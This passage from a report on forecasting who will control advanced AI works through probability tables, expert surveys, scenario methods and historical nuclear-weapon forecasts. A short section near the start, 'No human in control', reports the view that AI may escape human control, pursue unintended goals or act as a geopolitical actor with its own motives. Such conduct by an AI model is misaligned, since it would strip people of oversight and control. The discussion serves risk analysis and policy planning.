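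Nationalisation doesn't remove the risk of a power grab. A single national project would have fewer rivals able to stop it, and MIRI lists authoritarian power grabs among the dangers such a project would have to avoid. A forecaster who gives 49% to "the state" might therefore want to split that figure between a government that still answers to courts and voters and a small group that has taken control of the government.

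### No human in control

Some forecasters also assign a probability to nobody being in control, because they think developers may build AI more capable than people before learning how to make it reliably pursue its intended goals. MIRI considers loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and Pavel and colleagues suggest that AI could become a geopolitical actor with motives of its own. Others consider loss of control unlikely, but anyone who gives it more than a negligible chance needs another row in the table of candidates. If the forecaster in the opening example puts that chance at 20% regardless of who builds the technology, every human candidate's probability falls by a fifth.

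| Controller | If people certainly keep control | With a 20% chance that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 51% | 41% |
| State | 49% | 39% |
| No human | – | 20% |

A company still has an 85% chance of possessing the technology, and a state has a 15% chance. If companies in a close race were more likely to lose control than a state project without rivals, the company's chance of control would fall by more than a fifth and the state's by less.

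## Combining the uncertainties into a single forecast

The formula for first possession also works for other outcomes, such as a company keeping control or a government taking over. The forecaster only has to replace the formula's last term with the probability of that outcome, given the arrival date and the pathway.

### A worked example

The outcome in this example is "one company alone in control", meaning that a year after the technology arrives, a single company possesses it and decides how people use it. All the numbers are invented and are conditional on the technology arriving, whether early, in a middle period or late. The pathway is software-led if better software on existing chips is enough to produce the technology, and industry-led if new chips and factories are also needed.

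| Arrival | Chance of this period | Chance of a software-led pathway | Chance of the outcome if software-led | Chance of the outcome if industry-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Early arrival probably means a software-led pathway because there would be little time to build factories. It also favours control by one company because rivals and governments would have had less time to react. But late arrival could favour one company too, since the weaker companies might have gone bankrupt by then and left one survivor.

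Three periods and two pathways make six cases. The forecaster multiplies the chance of each case by the chance of the outcome in that case, then adds up the six results.

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of the outcome in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, software-led | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| Early, industry-led | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Middle, software-led | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
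| Middle, industry-led | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| Late, software-led | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Late, industry-led | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.447 |

The forecast is 0.447, or about 45%. Almost half of it comes from the first case, which has only a 27% chance. If there were a 10% chance that the technology never arrives, the forecast would fall to 0.9 × 0.447, or about 40%.

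The 0.8 in the first case is generous. One company has sole control only if a company gets the technology first, no rival catches up within the year, and no government takes over. If each of these conditions has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 73%.

### What each uncertainty contributes

If the forecaster learned when the technology will arrive, the forecast would move to 0.77 for an early arrival, 0.42 for the middle period and 0.16 for a late arrival. If the forecaster learned the pathway instead, the forecast would move to 0.605 if it was software-led or 0.21 if it was industry-led.

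To compare the two, a forecaster can use variance, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. It also equals the expected Brier score of a forecaster who gives the correct probability. Here the variance is 0.447 × 0.553, or about 0.247, so at the start the question is almost as uncertain as a coin toss.

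The share due to timing depends on how far the forecast would move. The forecaster squares the distance from 0.447 to each of the three possible new forecasts and averages the squares, weighted by the chance of each period:

0.3 × (0.77 − 0.447)² + 0.4 × (0.42 − 0.447)² + 0.3 × (0.16 − 0.447)² ≈ 0.056

This is about 23% of 0.247. The same method gives the other shares.

| What the forecaster finds out | Possible new forecasts | Share of variance explained | Expected Brier score |
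|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.447 | 0% | 0.247 |
| Pathway | 0.605 or 0.21 | 15% | 0.210 |
| Timing | 0.77, 0.42 or 0.16 | 23% | 0.191 |
| Both | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 | 26% | 0.182 |

Timing and pathway together explain 26% of the uncertainty, less than the 38% that their separate shares add up to, because each is evidence about the other. A forecaster who learns that arrival will be early already knows that the pathway is 90% likely to be software-led, so confirming the pathway adds little. The pathway explains 15% of the uncertainty if the forecaster learns it first, but less than four percentage points more if the forecaster already knows the timing. No single figure for the pathway's share of the uncertainty is therefore correct.

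About 74% of the variance remains even when the forecaster knows both the period and the pathway, because the forecaster still doesn't know how long the leader will stay ahead, whether its government will step in, or whether its own staff will cooperate. In the middle period with a software-led pathway, for example, the outcome has a 50% chance, which is as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can be.

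A forecaster can also test how much each input matters by changing it:

- Moving ten percentage points of probability from late to early arrival raises the total by about six points.
- Making the software-led pathway ten points less likely in every period lowers the total by only about two points.
- Making the outcome ten points less likely in all six cases lowers the total by the full ten points.

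With these numbers, two people who disagree about the total should probably start by discussing the chances of the outcome in each case, because they could argue about the pathways for a long time and hardly change the total.

The forecast also changes as time passes. If the early period ends without the technology, the forecaster drops the first two cases and divides the rest of the total, 0.216, by the remaining probability, 0.7. This lowers the forecast from 45% to about 31%.

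### If the forecaster ignores the link

Many forecasters would estimate timing and pathway separately. In the example, the overall chance of a software-led pathway is 0.27 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.6. A forecaster who uses 0.6 in every period assumes that the pathway doesn't depend on the date.

| Arrival | Forecast with the link | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Middle | 0.42 | 0.42 |
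| Late | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Total | 0.447 | 0.438 |

The total barely changes because the forecast is too low for early arrival and too high for late arrival, and these errors nearly cancel out. Checking only the total would therefore miss how much the link matters. A government using this forecast to prepare for early arrival would underestimate the chance of one company in control by nine percentage points.

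Ignoring the link also makes timing look less important. Timing then explains about 13% of the variance and the pathway about 5%. Together they explain about 18%, the sum of their separate shares, because neither uncertainty is evidence about the other. This confirms that the overlap in the original example came from the link.

### A survey of 47 possibilities

Experts have rated a much longer list of uncertainties than this example contains. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a method called morphological analysis, which maps a problem too complex for a single formula:

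1. Divide the problem into dimensions, such as who develops the technology and how fast it improves.
2. List the possible states of each dimension, called conditions.
3. Treat every way of choosing one condition from each dimension as a possible future.
4. Compare the conditions in pairs, and discard every future that contains a contradictory pair.
5. Group the remaining futures into a few scenarios.

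Kilian and colleagues combined 47 conditions across 14 dimensions into just over 15 million possible futures. That is too many to read through, but step 4 removes many at once. For example, AI that hardly improves is incompatible with AI that becomes superintelligent within days. Each of these conditions is one of four in its dimension, so ruling out the pair eliminates one future in sixteen, or nearly 945,000.

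The researchers sent surveys to AI companies, universities, AI safety groups and analysts in defence and intelligence. They received 79 responses about how likely each condition was and 42 about how much impact it would have. The table shows the average likelihood ratings most relevant to who would have advanced AI.

| Question | Average ratings | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it first? | Institution 0.70, nation 0.60, coalition 0.38, individual 0.31 | 1.99 |
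| Where? | US–EU 0.78, Asia-Pacific 0.54, elsewhere 0.27 | 1.59 |
| How widely do actors have it? | Multipolar 0.66, decentralised 0.49, centralised 0.38 | 1.53 |
| When? | 20–40 years 0.66, over 40 years 0.43, under 20 years 0.42 | 1.51 |

The 0.70 rating for "Institution" covers non-profits and universities as well as companies. "US–EU" includes close allies such as Japan and Australia. In a multipolar world, leading companies in several countries are roughly level, while in a centralised one a single laboratory or government programme has the technology.

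These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents thought arrival was most likely between about 2042 and 2062, whereas Lifland and colleagues think AI as good as top human experts may well arrive before 2028. The multipolar rating has held up better, since no company or country is far ahead yet.

#### Why the ratings are not probabilities

The ratings for the four types of actor add up to 1.99, but probabilities could total no more than 1 if only one type can be first. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, partly because some conditions overlap. They said the survey was meant to rank conditions, not predict a particular path.

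The ratings can support a ranking, with institutions first and individuals last, but not the sizes of the gaps. Dividing each rating by the total of 1.99 would give institutions 35%, nations 30%, coalitions 19% and individuals 16%. A 16% chance that one person develops the first advanced AI seems far too high, and the respondents probably didn't mean that. No condition in the survey had an average likelihood below 0.27, so the rating of 0.31 for individuals seems to mean roughly "one of the least likely".

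The scores for combinations have a similar problem. Kilian and colleagues rated human-level AI 0.51 and a competitive take-off 0.55, and averaged them to get 0.53 for the pair. A true joint probability can't exceed the probability of the less likely event, so it could be at most 0.51. If the two were independent, it would be about 0.28.

The researchers did look for links between conditions and found, for example, that a fast take-off had a strong negative correlation with arrival after more than 40 years. The worked example relies on links of this kind, but a correlation between ratings describes a pattern in people's answers, not the probability of a software-led pathway if AI arrives in 2030.

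An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs of conditions into four groups with similar scores, and each group became a scenario. Two conditions can end up in the same group because respondents rated them alike, even if neither makes the other more likely. This may be why the scenario with a fast take-off, called "Emergence", takes place in Asia. Respondents gave a fast take-off an impact of 0.88, which is closer to the 0.66 they gave development in the Asia-Pacific region than to the 0.20 they gave development in the US or EU.

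### Scenarios without probabilities

Other researchers use morphological analysis but decline to say how likely the results are. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, published five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is:

- In "Plateau", progress slows and smaller, cheaper models spread widely.
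- In "Big AI", three American companies come to dominate the market.
- In "Diplomacy", a serious incident leads governments to cooperate on safety.
- In "Arms Race", the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security.
- In "Take-off", AI rapidly improves itself.

Each scenario has two endings. "Big AI" can end with businesses relying on AI agents for much of their work, or with the three companies threatening to withdraw their services from governments that try to regulate them. In the second ending, the companies have both the technology and a good deal of control over the states that are supposed to govern them.

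The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. That gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The researchers removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't automate AI research, since governments would have less reason to start one. They also left out a world with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. They didn't think this world was unlikely, but they considered scenarios with misuse more relevant to policy, so a missing scenario isn't necessarily an improbable one.

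The researchers considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so that policymakers would take each scenario seriously and discuss the decisions that could lead to it. This is reasonable, since a minister who hears that a scenario has a 10% chance may stop reading. But without likelihoods, readers have little to work from when events favour one scenario over another. In "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026 and investors have lost interest in ever-larger projects, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic points to faster progress. "Plateau" should now get less attention than it did in 2025, but readers have no initial likelihood to revise down.

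The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes a stronger case against probabilities. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. The office built its original 2023 scenarios from five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. Researchers eliminated the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, including how concentrated frontier AI development is and how long its leaders' advantages last.

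When a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, readers may supply their own. Someone who treats all five scenarios in each set as equally likely would get a 40% chance of slower progress from the British set, which has two such scenarios, and 20% from the Centre for Future Generations set, which has one. Neither organisation intended its scenarios to imply these probabilities.

The Government Office for Science also expresses some likelihoods in words. It puts estimates of how likely its scenarios are outside the report's scope, but it states in its key findings that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". A reader can't tell whether that means a 60% or a 95% chance.

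Some scenario methods produce probabilities. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposes one called judgmental distillation mapping, which can handle 6 to 30 scenarios. The method takes a lot of resources and needs a diverse group of experts.

### Planning for many outcomes

A government can also look for what planners call a robust policy, one that does acceptably well whoever ends up in control. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions on advanced AI, those worth taking under many outcomes.

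Suppose a government scores three policies out of 10. These scores are also invented.

| Policy | One company alone in control | Any other outcome | Average score at 44.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the leading company's board and owners | 9 | 2 | 5.1 |
| A treaty between states | 1 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Inspectors with access to every large data centre | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The inspectors have the best average score, and this holds as long as the chance that one company is in control is between 29% and 57%. An official who puts that chance at 35% and another who puts it at 50% can therefore agree on the policy while still disagreeing about the chance.

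But they still need a rough probability. If the government learned that the technology would arrive early, the chance would rise to 77% and the company rules would be best, with an average score of 7.4. If it learned that the technology would arrive late, the chance would fall to 16% and the treaty would be best, with an average score of 6.9. Knowing the period would raise the government's average score from 6.0 to about 6.7, while knowing the pathway would raise it to only about 6.4. In this example, the government should pay more for research on timing than for research on the pathway.

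A robust policy also isn't always available. If the inspectors scored 4 in both columns, one of the other policies would have a higher average score at every probability. A cautious government might still choose inspectors because their worst score is higher than either alternative's. It would give up some expected benefit to avoid a disaster, which can be sensible when a mistake would be permanent. The choice then depends on both how much risk people will accept and what they expect to happen.

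Robust planning also depends heavily on the list of outcomes. In the table, "any other outcome" covers outcomes as different as a democratic government, a dictator, ten competing companies and no human control at all. Inspectors might score 6 in some of these cases and 0 in others.

### For and against using numbers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that vague language lets experts avoid being wrong. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), he gives the example of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In the policy example, the treaty is best at 20% and the company rules are best at 80%, so two officials could accept the same sentence and draw opposite conclusions. Tetlock says prominent experts have little incentive to be clearer because they risk losing status if a numerical forecast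 turns out wrong.

Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to see. Ratings that add up to 1.99 need explaining, but readers could easily miss the problem if experts had instead called institutions "likely", nations "fairly likely" and coalitions "possible".

A common objection is that numbers look more precise than they are. The third decimal place in 0.447 is useful only for checking the arithmetic. If the forecaster's six chances of the outcome could all be ten percentage points too high or too low, the total could be from 35% to 55%. The formula can't show that the inputs are wrong or that an important case is missing. A forecaster can partly answer this objection by giving a range and publishing the inputs, but people who repeat a forecast tend to drop the range.

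The evidence for numerical forecasting also may not apply to questions like these. The tournaments in which Tetlock's teams did well mostly asked about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A forecast of who will control a new technology in fifteen years covers a much longer period. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%.

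Forecasts can also change what they predict. A government that hears there is a 77% chance that one company alone will have control may pass a law to prevent it. If the law works, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. Stating the assumption, such as "if the government does nothing new", makes the forecast clearer, but nobody can score it once the government acts.

The argument from deep uncertainty is harder to answer, because forecasters cannot assign a probability to an outcome they have not thought of. But people who reject numbers still have to decide how much money and attention each possibility deserves. When the Government Office for Science discarded combinations as implausible, it was making a rough judgement of probability. Numbers seem worth using when a plausible change in the probability would change the decision. If the inspectors are the best choice at any probability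 from 29% to 57%, and all credible forecasts fall within that range, a more precise forecast would not change the decision.

Some forecasters want to combine the two approaches. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose writing scenarios first and then estimating how likely each is. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, develop this into a procedure that breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the early signs that it is happening. They turn those signs into questions with clear answers, keep those most useful for the decision, and update the scenarios as forecasts change.

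For "one company alone in control", forecasters might ask about early signs, such as whether the leading developer's lead passes twelve months or whether a government demands a copy of its best model. They could answer these questions within a year or two, much closer to the period for which there is evidence of forecasting skill. They would still have to judge how much each answer should change the long-range forecast, and they can't check that judgement until the technology arrives.

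## How accurate past forecasts of possession have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of who will control advanced AI, but some forecasts about nuclear weapons are old enough to check.

### The Soviet bomb

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and its officials wanted to know how long that would last. This was easier to forecast than most questions about possession because the technology already worked, the Americans knew how they had built it, and only the Soviet Union had both the resources and the motive to follow soon. Even so, the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, surprised almost everyone.

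The forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the CIA's own history. Time's *World War III Preview* is the source for Langmuir.

| Who made the forecast | When | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
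| Groves again | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably 1965 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1945–46 | Perhaps 1948–49 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, thought three years might be enough for the Soviets to build an atomic bomb, which was nearly right. Groves told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. The CIA repeated its "most probable" date of mid-1953 five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

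Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait. Groves knew that the United States and its allies had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. He also thought Soviet industry was too weak, and American industrialists encouraged this belief. Houghton (2014), in *Industrial Hubris*, describes what they told him and other officials in mid-1945:

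- The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant, even with the basic plans.
- The president of Westinghouse thought an electromagnetic separation plant would take at least three years to become fully operational, even with German help.
- The vice president of Union Carbide thought a gaseous-diffusion plant would take at least ten years.

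The Soviet Union needed only one of these plants, and its first bomb used plutonium. DuPont's estimate, counted from June 1945, gives a date between mid-1949 and mid-1950. Groves had therefore heard a fairly good estimate for the Soviet route, though it covered only the plant, not the bomb. His own estimate of 20 years was twice the longest of the three. Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one's own country did.

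The CIA also set its earliest possible date for the first Soviet atomic test too late. In June 1947 its analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor. The United States had reached that stage in December 1942 and held its first test 31 months later. The analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, five months before that date.

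The analysts were also wrong about uranium. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals. The analysts trusted the surveys despite a report from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviets. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium. Until at least 1950, the analysts also believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had brought the Soviets no benefit.

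More work on the forecast of the Soviet bomb made it worse. A range of 1950 to 1953 became a most probable date of mid-1953, which Steury notes was more precise but less accurate. The CIA may not have worked on the question very hard, though, since its analysis office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none to it.

The physicists' forecast was closer than Groves's, partly by luck. They thought the main difficulty was the physics, which Soviet scientists could clearly manage. According to Gordin, the obstacles Groves worried about, such as scarce uranium and ruined factories, slowed the Soviets most. But Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin's power to force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else.

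Many forecasters also failed to say what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. The predicted date also tended to slip, and people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Experts who gave the same number had often reached it by different and even contradictory arguments, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

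Nearly all of these forecasters were right about who would get the bomb next and wrong about when.

### A test with probabilities

The Soviet case is one event, and few of the forecasters gave probabilities. A proper test requires many numerical forecasts and enough time to see whether they came true. Tetlock asked suitable questions in 1988 and 1997 and could score the answers in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

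Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, including 4 specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 34 people did, including 11 such specialists. The others were highly educated people from other fields. Each time, the forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change or regions would break away, a subject in which 9 of them specialized.

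India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The researchers had asked about India only in 1988 but about Pakistan and North Korea both times, so the three countries account for five changes in 42 cases, a base rate of 12% over 25 years.

#### How the forecasters scored

The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

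Low scores are easy to get when events are rare. A person who answered 0% to every 25-year nuclear question would score 1 on the 12% of questions where something happened and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.12. A fair test therefore compares forecasters with simple rules as well as with each other, and the table includes two such rules. The second is hard to beat because it uses the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

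| Question and horizon | Always say 0% | Always say the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Nuclear weapons, all** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
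| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Borders, all** | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters. At 10 and 25 years, they also beat both simple rules by a wide margin. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse than the other forecasters, but the difference could easily be chance. Everyone was less accurate on longer-range forecasts, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

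The Brier score can be split into parts that show where the specialists' advantage came from:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is small if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so the forecaster can't change it. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates the cases that happen from those that don't. For the specialists on nuclear weapons, the sum is 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists were much better at distinguishing between countries. Their resolution removed about 59% of the uncertainty, compared with about 30% for the others.

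*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country.

| Country | Specialists | Non-specialists | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
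| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The specialists gave higher probabilities to all three countries that acquired nuclear weapons and lower ones to most that didn't. One of them wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. This specialist worried mainly about South Asia and North Korea.

The follow-up suggests that the spread of nuclear weapons was easier to forecast than border changes because it has fairly regular causes. A state needs the means to acquire the weapons, and its leaders must think the benefits outweigh the sanctions and other drawbacks. The causes of border changes vary much more from place to place.

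#### How much weight the study can bear

The samples are tiny, and only three countries account for every "yes". The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, but a forecaster who was right about Pakistan over 10 years was very likely to be right over 25. The evidence for the specialists' advantage is therefore weaker than the tests suggest.

Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3% had to write 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding makes little difference to Brier scores, but it hides whether forecasters could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one, which could matter a great deal for a catastrophe.

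The study also scored declared status, which is different from possession. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s but has never declared them. A forecaster who gave Israel a 0% chance of a declaration got a perfect score, and one who expected it to keep and expand its arsenal had no way to record that forecast.

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about slow-changing subjects that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They left out countries such as Iceland, which would have been too easy, and questions such as who would be US president in 25 years, which would have been hopeless. The results therefore show that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but not how often.

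Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first period gave long-range answers that were too low by this formula. The nuclear specialists came closest. But the formula assumes a constant risk, and a forecaster may have good reasons to expect the risk to fall.

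A good record can also depend on a disaster not happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year versions of that question against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). We can't tell from a single history whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky.

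### Predicting too many nuclear powers

The US government has declassified enough of its own forecasts to check how accurate they were. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examined nearly 200 US assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. An assessment counted as correct if it gave an event more than a 50% chance and the event happened within the time limit, usually ten years, or if it gave less than a 50% chance and the event didn't happen in that time.

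The average hides a large change, which appears in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| Year | Testable assessments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 39% |
| 1958 | 25 | 56% |
| 1960 | 36 | 92% |
| 1961 | 32 | 81% |
| 1963 | 27 | 85% |

The early mistakes were mostly false alarms. At least twice in the 1950s, analysts wrongly expected each of seven friendly countries to seek nuclear weapons: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Of the 14 judgements they stated as certain in 1957 and 1958, only six were right.

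According to the appendix's figures, someone who always predicted "no" would have been right about 58% of the time in 1957–58, while the analysts were right 49% of the time. From 1960 to 1966, always predicting "no" would have been right about 64% of the time, and the analysts were right about 87% of the time.

Miller concludes that the forecasts improved because the intelligence agencies learned from their early failures. Other explanations fit less well. President Kennedy cared more about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower had, but the forecasts improved before he took office. New spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those for which the forecasts improved, and a photograph of a reactor reveals little about what a government intends to do with it.

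These assessments are limited evidence about forecasts of possession because they were mainly about intentions, which come well before possession. Many covered the same countries again every year or two, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. Another 54 assessments were too vague to score because they used words like "could" or "might".

The false alarms were part of a wider tendency to predict too many nuclear powers. In 1963 Kennedy warned that there might eventually be 25 or more, and there are now nine. American analysts often started with a list of countries able to build a bomb, and Kemp's work on centrifuges shows how long such a list can be.

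In the 1940s nobody doubted that Stalin wanted the bomb, but forecasters underestimated the Soviet Union's ability to build one. By the late 1950s many countries could build one, and forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many would want to. Someone who had learned only from the Soviet test in 1949 would have concluded that forecasts should be more alarming, and would have done badly ten years later.

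The causes of proliferation can also change, so forecasters can't assume that lessons from one period will hold in the next, even with 80 years of nuclear history to draw on. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, fitted statistical models to data from one period, tested their predictions on other periods, then moved the period forward and repeated the process. If the causes had stayed the same, a model built on any period should have predicted the others about equally well. Kaplow found that the causes had shifted. Nuclear technology has become easier to get, and most countries have signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

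### Races against rivals who were not racing

Forecasts of a rival's progress matter most when they persuade a country to speed up. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in which the United States raced to overtake a rival that turned out to be behind, in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

Many of the scientists who pressed for the atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States went ahead and was spending 0.4% of its national income on the project by 1944.

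Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. Even a small chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs was worth spending a great deal of money to prevent. But the project continued after Allied investigators found strong evidence in late 1944 that Germany was far from having a bomb. By then it had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and no longer depended on the forecast of a German bomb being true.

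The second was the missile gap. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might be able to win a war with a surprise attack. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, at a single site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet Union had been first to test such a missile, in 1957, but the experts wrongly assumed that it had gone on to build large numbers of them.

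Analysts in the US Army and Navy had disagreed with the high estimates, but others dismissed their view. The services' interests may have affected their forecasts. In the 1940s, according to Gordin, the Air Force expected a Soviet bomb soon, which made its bombers more important, while the Navy expected a long wait. Each could find data to support its view.

Belfield and Ruhl argue that both sprints brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. That is clearest for the atomic bomb, since Soviet spies could copy the American work. It is harder to show for missiles, because the Soviet Union had already tested one and the United States would probably have built its own anyway.

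In the 1980s, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. Many Americans worried that Japan would leapfrog their computer industry. *Project START*, an article in a journal for computer scientists, reports that the United States, Europe and Britain each responded with new research programmes, called MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the project had veered away from advancing AI, although American experts who saw one of its machines were impressed. By the end, according to a news story reprinted by San José State University, Japan had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, and the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

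These examples are famous because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't show how often such fears are mistaken. The Soviet Union did build a hydrogen bomb soon after the United States, and American officials publicly predicted China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place in 1964. Nobody seems to have listed all the feared rivals and checked how many were really racing.

Belfield and Ruhl think such mistakes are especially likely with AI because software is hard for outsiders to verify and a country can easily fake progress. In 2022 they thought warnings that China was ahead were exaggerated. The measured lag of Chinese models in 2026, mostly three to eight months, supports their view that China was not ahead. But it also shows that China was a serious competitor, so a forecaster who dismissed every warning about a rival as another missile gap would have been wrong too.

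### Forecasts that change the outcome

The missile gap and Fifth Generation forecasts started or sped up programmes in the countries that feared falling behind. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini see the same danger with AGI. If enough powerful companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable and that the first to build it will have a great advantage, they will compete to build it, and their belief may be a large part of why it arrives.

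Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Warnings in the 1960s that dozens of countries would get nuclear weapons helped motivate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. We therefore cannot know whether Kennedy's figure of 25 or more was a bad forecast or a good forecast of what would have happened without the treaty.

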